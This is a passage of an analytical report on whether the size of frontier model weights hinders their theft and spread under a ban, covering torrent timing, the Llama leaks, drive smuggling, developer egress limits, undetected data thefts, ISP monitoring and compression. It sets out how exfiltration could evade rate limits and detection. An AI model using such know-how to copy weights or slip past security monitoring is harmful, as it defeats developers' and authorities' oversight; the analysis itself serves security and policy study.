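- u_i is the upload speed of recipient i, and Σu_i is the sum of these speeds over all recipients.

When one sender serves everyone, the time is at least

max(NF/u_s, F/d_min)

To send a file of size F to N recipients, the sender has to upload N copies, which takes NF/u_s at upload speed u_s. The slowest recipient has to download one copy, which takes F/d_min at download speed d_min. The longer of these two times is the minimum time needed to reach everyone.

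When the recipients also upload, the time is at least

max(F/u_s, F/d_min, NF/(u_s + Σu_i))

The sender now has to upload each piece only once, which takes F/u_s. The slowest recipient still has to download the whole file. The participants still have to deliver N copies, but they can use everyone's upload capacity, which gives the last term.

Suppose someone wants to send K3 to 100 people, and everyone uploads at 20 Mbit/s and downloads at 300 Mbit/s. A single sender would need 7.2 days per copy, or 722 days for all 100. With a torrent, the sender still needs 7.2 days to upload every piece once, but the recipients also upload pieces to each other. Each recipient needs at least half a day to download the file, and the whole group, uploading together, needs just under 7.2 days to upload 100 copies. The minimum time is therefore about a week, compared with about two years for a single sender.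 For 1,000 recipients, a single sender would need almost 20 years, but the minimum for a torrent would still be about a week, because each additional recipient adds as much upload capacity as the sender has.

Real torrents are slower than this limit, mainly because people stop uploading once they have the file. If only ten of the 100 recipients uploaded anything, the total capacity would fall to 220 Mbit/s and the transfer would take at least 66 days. But an original sender with an upload speed of 1 Gbit/s could serve all 100 people in about two weeks, even if none of them uploaded anything.

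The method is vulnerable at the start because nobody else can have the complete model until the sender has uploaded every piece at least once, however many people are taking part. If the authorities cut off a sender with a 20 Mbit/s connection on the sixth day, the recipients would have at most 83% of the file between them and no working model. A large file gives the authorities several days to find a sender with a connection this slow, but a sender with gigabit fiber would finish in an afternoon.

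People can also spread a large file without torrents. If each person who has K3 sends a copy to someone new every week, the number of holders doubles weekly. More than 100 people would have it after seven weeks, and more than 1,000 after ten. This assumes that everyone keeps sending copies and always knows someone else to send one to, which is a lot to expect of people who are breaking the law. But doubling makes the file's size matter less than we might expect. With a file ten times as large, each round of copying would take ten times as long, but reaching the same number of people would take no more rounds.

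Torrents also have a cost in secrecy, because participants in a public one can generally see each other's network addresses.

### Two leaks of Llama models

The best-known leak of a large language model happened by torrent. On February 24, 2023, Meta began offering a family of models called LLaMA to approved researchers. A week later, a user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent of all four models, according to a report at the time in *The Verge* and *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The models had 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, the four total about 236 gigabytes.

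VICE's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called Meta's model the first proprietary AI model from a major technology company to leak to the public. The link spread quickly, and CyberScoop found the model easy to download from several torrents. Users also uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. Meta sent takedown requests, and at least one copy on GitHub went offline. But within weeks people had adapted the model to run on ordinary hardware, and Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a laptop.

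A size of 236 gigabytes didn't prevent this. At 20 Mbit/s, the first upload would have taken 26 hours, an inconvenience at most. K3 is between six and seven times as large, so uploading it at that speed would take a week. That would put some people off, but probably not someone determined to release the model.

But the leak was not covert. Someone posted the link on a public forum, journalists wrote about it within days, and Meta knew which models had leaked. Most people who downloaded LLaMA had little reason to fear prosecution. The case shows that a company's takedown campaign can't recall a popular file of this size, but not that people could have spread the file without the authorities finding out. It is also a weak test of how well a developer can guard a first copy, since Meta was giving the weights to people outside the company.

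Llama 3.1 405B, which leaked in July 2024, is closer in size to the models of 2026. GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* reports that the leaked file was almost 820 gigabytes, close to the calculated 810. According to the newsletter, the file appeared in a Hugging Face repository by accident, and the leak reached 4chan a day before the official release. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* dates that release to July 23.

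The file size mattered because the leak came only one day before the official release. A home user with a 20 Mbit/s upload would have needed nearly four days to pass on a single copy, and by then anyone could get the model from Meta. People with fast connections could have downloaded it in a few hours if someone with an equally fast connection was uploading. Meta also published a version at eight bits per parameter, as Willison noted in *Introducing Llama 3.1*, which halved the amount of data. The official release removed most of the reason to keep sharing the leaked torrent, so nobody learned how long 820 gigabytes of weights would have stayed available if they had not been officially released.

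### Larger collections that people share by torrent

LibreAGI, a members-only archive, uses torrents to preserve open-weight models in case their hosts remove them. PyTorchKR's *LibreAGI* (2026), an article on a Korean site for AI programmers, examined the archive's public catalog as of November 30, 2026. The catalog listed 33 items totaling about 936 gigabytes. Of these, 30 belong to the Qwen family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and 23 are models that someone had modified so that they no longer refuse requests.

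The archive is an existing network of volunteers who share unrestricted models, which is roughly what an enforcer would worry about. But it is small. Its 33 items together take up 60% as much space as K3, and the largest is only 84.5 gigabytes. The models are also legal, and when PyTorchKR checked on December 1, all 30 of the original repositories in the catalog were still on Hugging Face without access restrictions. So far, LibreAGI is a precaution against a removal that hasn't happened, and it has chosen models that volunteers can store easily.

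People already share large collections unrelated to AI over the internet, some of them far larger than K3. In 2010, when home connections were many times slower, the volunteer group Archive Team released a 640-gigabyte torrent of web pages from GeoCities, a hosting service that had closed. The pirate library Anna's Archive wrote in 2024 that its collections were approaching a petabyte, or 1,000 terabytes, which is more than 600 times the size of K3. Authors suing Meta for copyright infringement wrote in a 2025 filing that the company had downloaded at least 81.7 terabytes of pirated material by torrent, the equivalent of 52 copies of K3.

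These examples show that torrents can handle a terabyte. They are less useful as a guide to how a banned model would spread, because people can use part of a library. A volunteer who keeps 500 gigabytes of books can read those books, and the whole collection can survive even if each volunteer holds only a small fraction. Volunteers could preserve a model in the same way, but anyone who wants to run it has to collect all of it. Meta is also not typical of the people who share files, since it has some of the fastest connections in the world.

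### Torrents that lose their uploaders

A torrent works only while someone is uploading, and people who have finished downloading close the program or delete the file to free up space. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2005), in *Measurements, Analysis, and Modeling of BitTorrent-like Systems*, found that the arrival rate of new downloaders also falls exponentially, so files soon become hard to download. Connections and disks have improved enormously since then, but people still have little reason to keep uploading once they have the file.

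Large files are probably harder to keep available. K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes of disk space, and each further copy takes a home user days to upload. Fewer people want such a file because it is expensive to run. A ban would add a legal risk that grows with every week of uploading, whereas someone who downloads the file and disconnects is exposed only briefly.

How long a torrent survives depends heavily on how many seeders it starts with. Suppose that each seeder has a 20% chance of quitting in any month and that nobody replaces those who leave. A torrent with ten seeders then has about an even chance of having at least one left after a year. One with 100 seeders is almost certain to have at least one left after a year, but its chance falls below 40% after two years. The 20% rate is an assumption, and a model that many people wanted would keep attracting new seeders. Still, a file can be widely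 available in its first month and hard to find two years later, and an enforcer who can't stop the initial spread may be able to speed up the decline.

LibreAGI's rules are designed to counter this. Members earn credit for seeding models, in proportion to file size and time spent seeding, and they earn four times the normal rate for a model with only one remaining copy. The operators evidently expect some models to come close to disappearing, even though all are legal and none is larger than 84.5 gigabytes. It is unclear whether the extra credit works, because the public catalog doesn't give the number of copies and PyTorchKR could not check how many members were really seeding.

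When the last seeder disconnects, the torrent stops spreading the file, but many people who downloaded it may still have it on disk. Any of them can start uploading again years later or give someone a copy on a drive. The decline of a torrent therefore makes a banned model harder for strangers to obtain, but may have little effect on people who know someone with a copy.

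## Storing and carrying weights on physical drives

Someone who gets K3 from an acquaintance may not need the internet, because the file fits on a drive small enough to hand over. Premise 2 covers the cost of both storing and moving large files. The storage cost is easier to check because it depends mostly on retail prices.

### What it costs to keep one copy

The smallest suitable device is a microSD card, which is used in cameras, phones and game consoles and measures 15 by 11 by 1 millimeters. In late November 2026, *Enjoy exceptional value on this 2TB Team Group Pro+ microSD card* (Jennings, 2026) reported a two-terabyte card on sale for $289.99. K3 would fit on it with more than 400 gigabytes left over. V4-Flash fits on a 256-gigabyte card, which Amazon was selling for $49.99, according to *256GB SanDisk U3 C10 microSD Express Card* (phoinix, 2026), a post on the bargain site Slickdeals.

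Portable solid-state drives (SSDs) use the same kind of memory chip but are much faster. Samsung's two-terabyte T9 is about as long and wide as a bank card and 14 millimeters thick, and was on sale for $349.99 (Collins, 2026, *Our top-ranked Samsung T9 2TB portable SSD2*). Hard disks, which store data on spinning magnetic platters, are bulkier and slower but far cheaper per terabyte. A 20-terabyte external disk cost $500 (Jennings, 2026, *Seagate’s shuckable 20TB desktop hard drive is down to $500*).

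The table shows how many copies of each model these devices hold and what each copy costs if the owner fills the device.

| Device | Approximate size | Price | Copies of K3 | Copies of V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 GB memory card | 15 × 11 × 1 mm | $50 | none | 1 ($50) |
| 2 TB memory card | 15 × 11 × 1 mm | $290 | 1 ($290) | 12 ($24 each) |
| 2 TB portable SSD | 88 × 60 × 14 mm | $350 | 1 ($350) | 12 ($29 each) |
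| 20 TB hard disk | 15 × 10 × 3 cm without its case | $500 | 12 ($42 each) | about 125 ($4 each) |

These are Black Friday prices. The T9 cost $489.99 before the sale, and another Slickdeals post, *20TB Seagate Expansion Desktop Hard Drive* (Sarpanch_chd, 2026), gives the disk's regular price as $630. Even at regular prices, a drive for K3 costs about a thousandth as much as the half-million-dollar server that runs the model at full speed. The closed models might be larger than K3, but three copies of a hypothetical ten-trillion-parameter model of 5.6 terabytes would fit on one 20-terabyte disk.

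### The price rises of 2026

Storage became much more expensive in 2026, mainly because AI data centers were buying so much of it. Hard disks and SSDs had both doubled in price by September, according to Shanklin (2026), in *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI*. Tom's Hardware's *Memory cards and flash drives prices rocket 124%* compared Amazon's prices in April 2026 with the lowest prices of 2025 for seven lines of memory cards and USB sticks, and found a median rise of 123%. A 512-gigabyte SanDisk microSD card had gone from $36.99 to $104.50. Using 2025's lowest prices as the baseline overstates the increase somewhat, but prices didn't come back down. In late November, Horne (2026), in *Save 35% on the 512GB SanDisk Extreme microSD card*, called $119.99 the lowest price in six months for the latest version of that card.

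High-capacity hard disks also depend on helium, which lets manufacturers fit in more platters, and Qatar produces about a third of the world's helium. Loynds (2026), in *Hard Drive Prices Have More Than Doubled*, reports that Iranian missiles struck Qatar's Ras Laffan industrial complex in March. Relief for SSD buyers may have to wait for new factories in 2027, according to Sozinov's *SSD prices explode by 303 % in a year*, and Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs* reports that hard-disk makers have sold their entire supply through 2027.

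Premise 2 still fails for people who intend to run the model. If prices tripled again, a memory card for K3 would cost about $870, which is trivial compared with the price of the server. A card for V4-Flash would cost $150, while the desktop computer that runs it costs several thousand dollars.

Higher prices matter more for people who keep a model without running it, such as volunteers who preserve models in case hosts remove them. If 1,000 volunteers each bought a T9 to hold K3, they would spend $350,000 in total, and each would have a reason to erase the model and reuse the drive. Idle copies might therefore disappear a little faster while storage is expensive. But a few volunteers with large hard disks could keep dozens of copies for about $42 per copy, and many people already own a drive with enough free space.

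### How fast is a carried disk?

People in computing call it a sneakernet when someone carries data to its destination instead of sending it over a network. We can compare a carried disk with an internet connection by working out its effective speed:

effective speed in bits per second = data on the disk in bits ÷ travel time in seconds

K3 is 12.48 trillion bits, so carrying it on a drive for ten hours (36,000 seconds) transfers it at an average of about 350 Mbit/s, five times the median US upload speed. A full 20-terabyte disk holds 160 trillion bits, so carrying one on the same journey transfers data at about 4.4 Gbit/s, which hardly any home connection can match.

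These figures leave out the time needed to copy the data onto the drive and off again. At the speeds Collins lists for the T9, 1,950 megabytes a second for writing and 2,000 for reading, copying K3 would take 13 minutes each way. A large hard disk transfers perhaps 200 megabytes a second, so copying K3 would take more than two hours each way, and copying a full 20 terabytes would take 28 hours each way.

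| What the traveler carries | Ten-hour journey only | With writing and reading |
|---|---|---|
| K3 on a portable SSD | 347 Mbit/s | 332 Mbit/s |
| K3 on a hard disk | 347 Mbit/s | 242 Mbit/s |
| A full 20 TB hard disk | 4.4 Gbit/s | 0.68 Gbit/s |

The 4.4 Gbit/s figure is therefore more than six times too high for someone who starts with an empty disk. The SSD figure is more robust. Many computers can't use the T9's full speed, and SSDs often slow down during long writes, but at a quarter of the listed speeds the effective speed would still be almost 300 Mbit/s. Memory cards are slower, and writing K3 at 170 megabytes a second, the highest speed Horne lists for the 512-gigabyte SanDisk card, would take two and a half hours.

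Over long distances, carrying a disk is much faster than a slow home upload but slower than gigabit fiber, which moves K3 in about three and a half hours. Over short distances, carrying a disk is usually faster than both. Two people an hour apart could copy K3 to an SSD, deliver it and copy the files off in under an hour and a half.

Increasing the file size also slows delivery by disk much less than it slows an online transfer. A file ten times as large as K3 would take ten times as long to send online. It would still fit on one 20-terabyte disk, and the flight would take just as long, though copying would add almost two days.

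### Hard drives flown to Malaysia

*Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, describes the best-documented case of AI developers carrying data this way. In early March 2025, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of training data, including images, video and spreadsheets. In Malaysia, their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips, whose sale to China the United States restricts. The engineers later returned to China with several hundred gigabytes of data, including the finished model's parameters.

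Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* takes the figure to mean 80 terabytes on each drive, or 4.8 petabytes altogether. That is almost certainly a misreading, since no hard disk on sale in 2025 held close to 80 terabytes. If 80 terabytes was the total, each drive carried about 1.3 terabytes, an ordinary amount.

Eighty terabytes is 51 times the size of K3, so four passengers can carry far more than a frontier model. The company chose to fly the training data because sending it online could have taken months. That fits a connection of around 100 Mbit/s, over which the transfer would take 74 days. Sending the 500 gigabytes of results home over the same connection would have taken about 11 hours. The engineers could therefore probably have sent the weights online, but they could also carry them because they were flying home anyway.

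The case is less informative about whether authorities would notice. The engineers worried that customs officers would be suspicious of so many drives. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was looking into the matter only after the Journal's article appeared in June, three months after the flight, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). But Malaysian law did not treat servers with Nvidia chips as controlled goods, and customs officers had no list of forbidden data to check for. If weights were contraband, officers might ask more questions about 60 drives. They would have much less reason to ask about one, since people who back up photographs or play games on a handheld console may travel with a drive or card large enough for a model.

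The journalists learned how the operation worked from people involved in such trips. The company had registered a Malaysian entity with named directors and signed up for 300 servers. An investigator would have had several leads, none of which depended on the size of the data.

### Cuba's weekly package

Cuba's *Paquete Semanal*, or weekly package, shows that large amounts of data can spread widely by hand. Since about 2008, an informal network has copied roughly a terabyte of television, films, music and software onto drives each week and distributed it across the island. Fewer than 40% of Cubans were online in 2018, and the package was the main source of entertainment for millions of people.

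A terabyte a week is about 13 Mbit/s for each person who takes everything. That is slow for home broadband, but the distributors could offer it to people with no connection at all, and additional customers didn't reduce what the others received. At that rate, K3 would take up about a week and a half of deliveries. A network of ordinary people with ordinary drives can therefore supply a large part of a country with files of this size for years.

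It didn't do so in secret, however. Everyone in Cuba knew about the package, including the government, which largely tolerated it while the compilers kept out political material and pornography. The case therefore doesn't show how long the network would have lasted if the police had seriously tried to break it up. Demand was also unusually broad, because almost anyone can watch a television series, whereas few households could run K3.

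### Witnesses, access and the first delivery

Carrying weights on a disk, unlike sending them as a file, requires physical access to a machine or drive that holds them. This helps the developer prevent a first copy, because it can control who enters its buildings and what they may connect to its computers, though insiders have sometimes copied data without anyone noticing at the time. It does very little to prevent further copying, because everyone who holds a copy already has physical access to it.

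Each handover also creates a witness. A person who accepts a disk usually knows who supplied it and can tell the police, while someone who downloads a file from strangers may never learn their names. If each recipient has a 1-in-200 chance of informing the police, the chance that at least one does so is about 5% among ten recipients and over 99% among 1,000. That rate is only an assumption, but at any similar rate a small group could probably keep the secret and a mass movement almost certainly could not. However, an informer may know only one supplier, so each report could lead the police to a single person while the rest of the chain carried on.

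Finding new recipients also takes time. A link on a public forum can reach thousands of strangers in a day, while someone with a drive has to know and trust a person who wants the model, then meet them or trust a courier. A ban that pushed all copying onto physical drives would probably keep a model away from most of the public for a long time, which would be enough to meet the aims of some bans.

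A single delivery could defeat a ban meant to keep a dangerous model from every capable group, because the recipient can make the model available to others. If a traveler takes K3 to a country that doesn't enforce the ban, the recipient can put it on a fast public server for anyone to download, or sell access to it, without another courier. An enforcer would learn little about how far a model had spread by counting seized disks, since one delivery to a willing host may spread it further than 1,000 handovers among people who keep their copies to themselves. A treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose would leave fewer countries where such a host could operate openly, but it could not stop hosts in countries that refused to join.

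## Whether a transfer of this size would be noticed

Seized disks or network traffic can reveal to an authority that people are copying a banned model. According to premise 3, transfers as large as a frontier model attract notice, but that depends on who is watching and how much data they normally see.

### What counts as noticing

Nearly every transfer over the internet leaves a record. Routers count the bytes they forward, and providers add up each customer's monthly total. But the transfer stays covert until someone looks at the record, realizes that it may involve model weights, and reports it to an authority that can act.

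An authority also needs to know who took part. The leak of Meta's first LLaMA models was widely known within days, but an anonymous message board user had posted the torrent. Under a ban, that information would be enough to start sending takedown requests but not to prosecute anyone.

It also matters when the developer notices, mainly for the first copy. A developer can stop a theft it notices halfway through, but if it notices a year later, it can only help the police look for the thief.

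A developer that notices a theft may also prefer to keep quiet about it. Anthropic (2026) has proposed a US law that would treat the unauthorized taking of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident". The proposal would require developers to report serious security incidents to a federal agency within 15 days, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Even a prompt report could arrive long after the thief had passed the file on.

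### How a terabyte compares with normal traffic

A terabyte transfer stands out only where normal traffic is low. The table compares K3's 1.56 terabytes with the usual traffic at five places where someone might be measuring it.

| Where someone measures | Normal traffic | K3 equals |
|---|---|---|
| One AI server sending out text | 3.5 GB a day (estimate) | about 15 months of it |
| Average US cable household, uploads only | 58 GB a month | 27 months |
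| Average US cable household, all traffic | 711 GB a month | 2.2 months |
| All the text OpenAI generated in early 2024 | about 600 GB a day | 2.6 days |
| Frankfurt's internet exchange at busy times | over 15 terabits a second | less than a second |

The first row assumes a server that writes 10,000 tokens a second across all its users, at about four bytes per token. The OpenAI figure comes from Sam Altman, its chief executive, who said in February 2024 that OpenAI was generating about 100 billion words a day. At six bytes per word, that is 600 gigabytes a day.

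These two rows show why a developer should measure traffic close to the weights, where a copy of them stands out more. A file the size of K3 equals less than three days of the whole company's text output, so a guard who watched only the company's total traffic could miss it. But a single server that only answers questions would need more than a year to send out that much text.

### Limits on data leaving the developer

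Anthropic uses the large size of model weights as a defense. In May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, it announced that it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the secure systems that hold its weights.

The limit should make theft easier to catch. A thief who stays under it needs a long time to copy the file, which gives the company's other defenses more chances to catch the intrusion, while sending data faster produces unusual traffic that security systems can detect and block. Anthropic doesn't publish the rate it allows. If only one megabit per second could leave unnoticed, for example, K3 would take 144 days to copy, a hypothetical 5.6-terabyte model would take about 17 months, and DeepSeek V4-Flash, at 160 gigabytes, would take 15 days. Because copying time is proportional to file size, anything that makes the file smaller weakens the protection.

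The chance of being noticed is probably the best argument that size is an obstacle. Most company secrets are small. Although an engineer can leave the building with a model's architecture memorized, as RAND (2024) points out in a study of how to secure model weights, nobody can memorize a trillion parameters.

In its full report on the new measures, Anthropic called the limits "preliminary" and experimental, whereas it presented many of the other measures as established industry practice. It expected the limits to become low enough in time to make undetected theft very difficult, even for an attacker who had already broken into much of the company's network. Setting the limits had an immediate benefit, because it forced Anthropic to work out how data was leaving its systems. Anthropic added that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

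Later updates suggest that Anthropic steadily tightened its limits on outgoing data. In February 2026 it described them as making the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights more time-consuming and detectable", a weaker claim than the "very difficult" it had hoped for. "Multi-terabyte" is also a rare hint about the size of a closed model, and it fits the upper part of the range of a few hundred gigabytes to several terabytes. The limits were still among ten listed controls in August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of that document. Anthropic had attached caveats to six of the ten but redacted the caveats, so outsiders can't tell whether the limits were among the six.

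Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) says that the company's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. It also says that the company has reduced the number of people and automated programs with standing access to systems that hold weights. Blocking by default is a stronger measure than a rate limit, and it depends less on file size. A rate limit makes only large transfers stand out, but when a network blocks every unapproved connection, an attempt to send one megabyte is as anomalous as an attempt to send a terabyte. Size still matters for the connections that the company allows.

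Legitimate copying makes a theft harder to notice. Developers move weights themselves, for example when they start running a model in another data center, so some terabyte transfers are routine. Anthropic requires an employee who wants access to weights to give a reason and get a second person's approval, which at least gives the security team a list of requests to compare with the traffic. But some of the machines that hold the weights belong to cloud companies. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a developer's weights are no more secure than the cloud companies that host them. (The RSP is Anthropic's policy on which safeguards its models need.) This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't tell us how good the cloud companies' security is. They have their own security teams, and Anthropic requires them to have equivalent controls.

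### What RAND recommended

RAND, a nonprofit research organization, based its 2024 study largely on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. RAND assumed that the large size of frontier models would make theft "easier to monitor or prevent", but didn't test this. It also expected models to grow substantially, which has been only partly true of open-weight models, since K3's files are about twice the size of Llama 3.1 405B's.

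As short-term measures, RAND urged developers to keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and to give fewer people access to them. To defend against the most capable attackers, it recommended physical limits on bandwidth between the machines that hold the weights and the outside world. A physical limit doesn't depend on software, so it should hold even if an attacker controls the programs on the network. RAND thought the full set of advanced measures might take five years to develop and deploy, and that until then nobody could protect a model connected to the internet from the most capable attackers.

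The study has been influential. Google DeepMind's safety framework adopted RAND's five security levels to describe how well the company should protect its models. Anthropic introduced its limits on outgoing data about a year after RAND published the study. Anthropic describes them as "network-level" restrictions, which may be weaker than physical ones.

Progress against governments has been slower. Anthropic designed its protections for criminals, activists and corporate spies. It excludes nation-state attackers, as well as sophisticated insiders, whom it defines as people who have or can request access to the systems that process weights. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic said in August 2026 that no frontier developer could yet stop such attackers. It expected stopping them to get harder, partly because it keeps adding computing centers whose security varies and because stolen weights become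 more attractive as it closes other routes to its models.

### Large losses that nobody saw

In spring 2016 a CIA employee copied files from a network on which the agency developed hacking tools. The CIA found out about a year later, on March 7, 2017, when WikiLeaks announced that it had them. The agency's internal review, the *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), put the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. Investigators couldn't be more precise because the network didn't monitor its users. If the thief had given the data to a foreign government instead of publishing it, they wrote, "we might still be unaware of the loss".

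The CIA theft shows that terabytes of data can be taken from a security agency without anyone noticing, if the true amount was anywhere near the top of the range. It is weaker evidence about a developer that monitors its network. No one was watching the CIA's network, so the size of the theft could not have exposed it. Employees also shared administrator passwords, and nothing effective stopped them from using removable drives.

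The same review also has some evidence that large files are harder to steal. The network held a several-terabyte folder of finished tools, called Gold. Investigators concluded with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have it, even though WikiLeaks claimed to hold much more than it had published. One of their reasons was that the folder's size "made it harder to export". But Gold was also better protected than the rest, so we can't know how much its size contributed.

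The SolarWinds intrusion lasted even longer. Attackers believed to work for Russian intelligence put a backdoor into updates of a widely used program, and about 18,000 organizations installed it. The attackers then chose more than 200 of these organizations to break into, including several US government departments. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Nevo, who directs the RAND center that produced the weights study, said the attackers had an estimated 14 months of undetected access and copied very large amounts of data. The security company FireEye uncovered the operation in December 2020 after noticing that someone had registered an unfamiliar phone to an employee's account. However, the attackers took data from many organizations, and no one has published a total, so the case doesn't show that a terabyte could leave a single network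 unseen.

A more recent theft was much quicker. In February 2024 criminals broke into Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims for much of the United States, and said they had taken six terabytes, nearly four times the size of K3. The company says the data was copied between February 17 and 20, so if the criminals' figure is right, it left at an average of at least 140 Mbit/s. The company discovered the intrusion on February 21 because the attackers had encrypted its systems to demand a ransom. It did not confirm until March 7 that a large amount of data had been stolen.

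The three victims learned of the intrusions from a publication, a strange phone and a ransom demand, rather than from the volume of traffic. Anthropic had a similar but smaller incident in 2026, when contractors at outside vendors used some of its models without permission for several weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip. The contractors never had the weights, so the incident didn't test the limits on outgoing data, but it did test whether a leading developer notices misuse of its systems without outside help.

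Known cases are a biased sample. They omit thefts that no one discovered and most attempts stopped by a rate limit or an alert guard, which companies rarely announce. We therefore can't use these cases to estimate how often large thefts succeed. They do show that size alone doesn't guarantee that a transfer will be noticed, and that a victim can take from days to more than a year to find out.

For the first copy, premise 3 is true only if the developer has controls that would catch the transfer. If the security team knows what data should leave each machine and blocks the rest, a terabyte is an obstacle, probably a serious one for criminals and ordinary insiders. The public evidence for this is mostly Anthropic's description of its own controls, which Anthropic doesn't expect to stop a determined government.

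### What an internet provider can tell

Once the weights have left the developer's network, no security team is guarding them. The nearest equivalent is the internet provider, which carries the traffic when a customer sends or receives a copy.

A provider knows how much data each customer sends and receives, because it needs the totals to bill customers and plan its network. It can also see which addresses the customer's computer connects to. Most traffic is now encrypted, so the provider usually can't read the data, and a terabyte of weights looks much like a terabyte of anything else. Providers also have little reason to investigate a customer who pays the bill and doesn't slow other customers' connections. European Union law forbids governments from imposing a general duty on providers to monitor what they carry.

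A government could ask for the names of heavy users anyway, but the police could not search all their homes, and no court should let them. OpenVault found that 5.9% of US cable customers use more than two terabytes a month, no doubt mostly for video and games. In a country with 100 million connected households and the same habits, 5.9 million households would be on the list. If 1,000 people downloaded K3 in the same month and all of them were on it, only about one name in 5,900 would belong to someone who had downloaded the model.

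Uploads are a better signal than downloads because households upload so little. If one household in 1,000 uploaded more than a terabyte in a month, which is a guess, the list would have 100,000 names. Nearly all of these households would have an innocent explanation, such as backing up computers, running security cameras or publishing video. If 100 households on the list were passing on K3, they would account for about one name in 1,000. That is much better than the list of downloaders, but still too weak to justify a search.

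An authority looking for transfers that match the size of a model would have to check for many sizes, because open-weight models come in many versions. To add up the totals, a provider would have to keep detailed records of every customer's connections. This would mean collecting an enormous amount of information about innocent people, and a match might well be a false alarm.

Upload volume is more useful as supporting evidence. If an informer says that someone sent a banned model to a friend in March, the internet provider's records could show whether that household uploaded 1.5 terabytes that month. A court could reasonably give a match some weight. An upload of that size would also stand out much more on a small office's connection, or in a country where most people have only mobile internet, than at a university that exchanges scientific data all day.

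### Torrents and the addresses of their users

Public torrents are much easier to watch than private transfers, because anyone who joins one, including an investigator, can see the other participants' network addresses. The investigator doesn't need to break any encryption or ask a provider for everyone's records, and the torrent identifies the file being shared.

In 2010, Le Blond and colleagues showed that a single machine could collect the IP addresses of 148 million torrent users in 103 days. They also identified the original uploader's address for 70% of the files they examined. Companies that work for copyright owners routinely collect torrent users' addresses. In 2012, Chothia and colleagues at the University of Birmingham found that 40% of the monitors that contacted their test computers did so within three hours of the computers joining a torrent, and the slowest took 33 hours.

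The size of the weights helps the authorities notice a transfer, because it takes longer. At the median US speed, a five-gigabyte film downloads in about two minutes, so a viewer could disconnect before any monitor joined the torrent. K3 takes 11 hours at that speed. The person who starts the torrent is exposed the longest. At an upload speed of 20 Mbit/s, they would be the only participant with a complete copy for at least a week, making it fairly obvious that they were the source.

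To find the person behind an address, the investigator asks a court to order the provider to name the subscriber who was using it at that time. In the United States, the film company Strike 3 Holdings has brought thousands of lawsuits this way. Police use similar methods to find people who share child sexual abuse material, which is a closer parallel to a banned model because possessing the material is itself a crime.

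An IP address identifies an internet connection, which several people may share. In 2018 a US appeals court threw out a film company's case against Thomas Gonzales, whose connection served a care home where residents and visitors could use it. The court held that being the subscriber wasn't enough to make him liable. An address in a country that doesn't enforce the ban may not help an authority identify anyone, and some participants conceal theirs. An authority will therefore tend to identify careless people, who are probably not the ones a ban on dangerous models is most meant to stop.

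Someone also has to be watching the right torrent. Anyone who looks can see torrent users' IP addresses, but Meta's downloads of pirated material became public through internal documents it had to hand over in a lawsuit. A banned model would presumably get more attention than a library of books, and the police could find its torrent too if it were shared through a public link.

Private sharing is harder to notice. An investigator has to get into a members-only group before seeing any addresses, and two acquaintances who send each other a file directly need no public list. These transfers can stay secret for a long time, but they reach far fewer people.

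Premise 3 is therefore mostly false for onward copying, if it means that the volume of data would reveal the copying. An authority is much more likely to learn of a copy from a public link, an informer or a visible address. People can keep the distribution of a terabyte file secret, but this is hard to do for long if they spread it widely.

Even an authority that knows who is sharing a file can't always stop it. Between 2003 and 2008, the American record industry sued or threatened to sue about 35,000 people for sharing music. Many paid thousands of dollars to settle, but file sharing continued. A government trying to stop the spread of a banned model might do better, because it could impose much harsher penalties and far fewer people would want the file. It would still have to find the copies that people had already made.

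## Compression: how far the same model can be shrunk

Someone who wants to pass on K3 can compress the files Moonshot published before sending them. A compressed copy takes less time to send and needs less memory to run. The argument from file size therefore depends on premise 4, that nobody can make the file much smaller without losing the capability.

Lossless compression, as in a ZIP file, preserves the weights exactly, while lossy compression, as in a JPEG photograph, changes them slightly and so produces a slightly different model. Premise 4 is close to true of lossless compression. Lossy compression can shrink many models a great deal, though it saves less space when the developer has already stored the weights compactly.

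### Why lossless compression saves little

Lossless compression gives common values short codes and rare values long ones. Suppose a file uses four symbols, A, B, C and D, which would ordinarily take two bits each. If half of the symbols are A, a quarter are B, and C and D make up an eighth each, a program can write A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111. The average is then 1.75 bits per symbol. If the symbols come in random order, no lossless method can do better, because 1.75 bits is the entropy of each symbol:

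H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is each symbol's share of the file. If all four symbols were equally common, the entropy would be two bits per symbol and compression would save nothing.

Trained weights are harder to compress than English text, which keeps repeating the same letters and phrases. The weights look much more like noise. A common 16-bit format uses one bit for a weight's sign, eight for its exponent, which gives its rough size, and seven for its exact digits. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (Zhang, Sui and colleagues, 2025) found that the signs and digits are nearly random. The exponents are more predictable because most weights are of similar size. The models examined used only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents, and each exponent carried about 2.6 bits of information. With the eight bits for sign and digits, that makes about 10.6 bits of information in every 16 stored, so the best possible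 saving is about a third. *ZipServ* (2026) finds the same limit.

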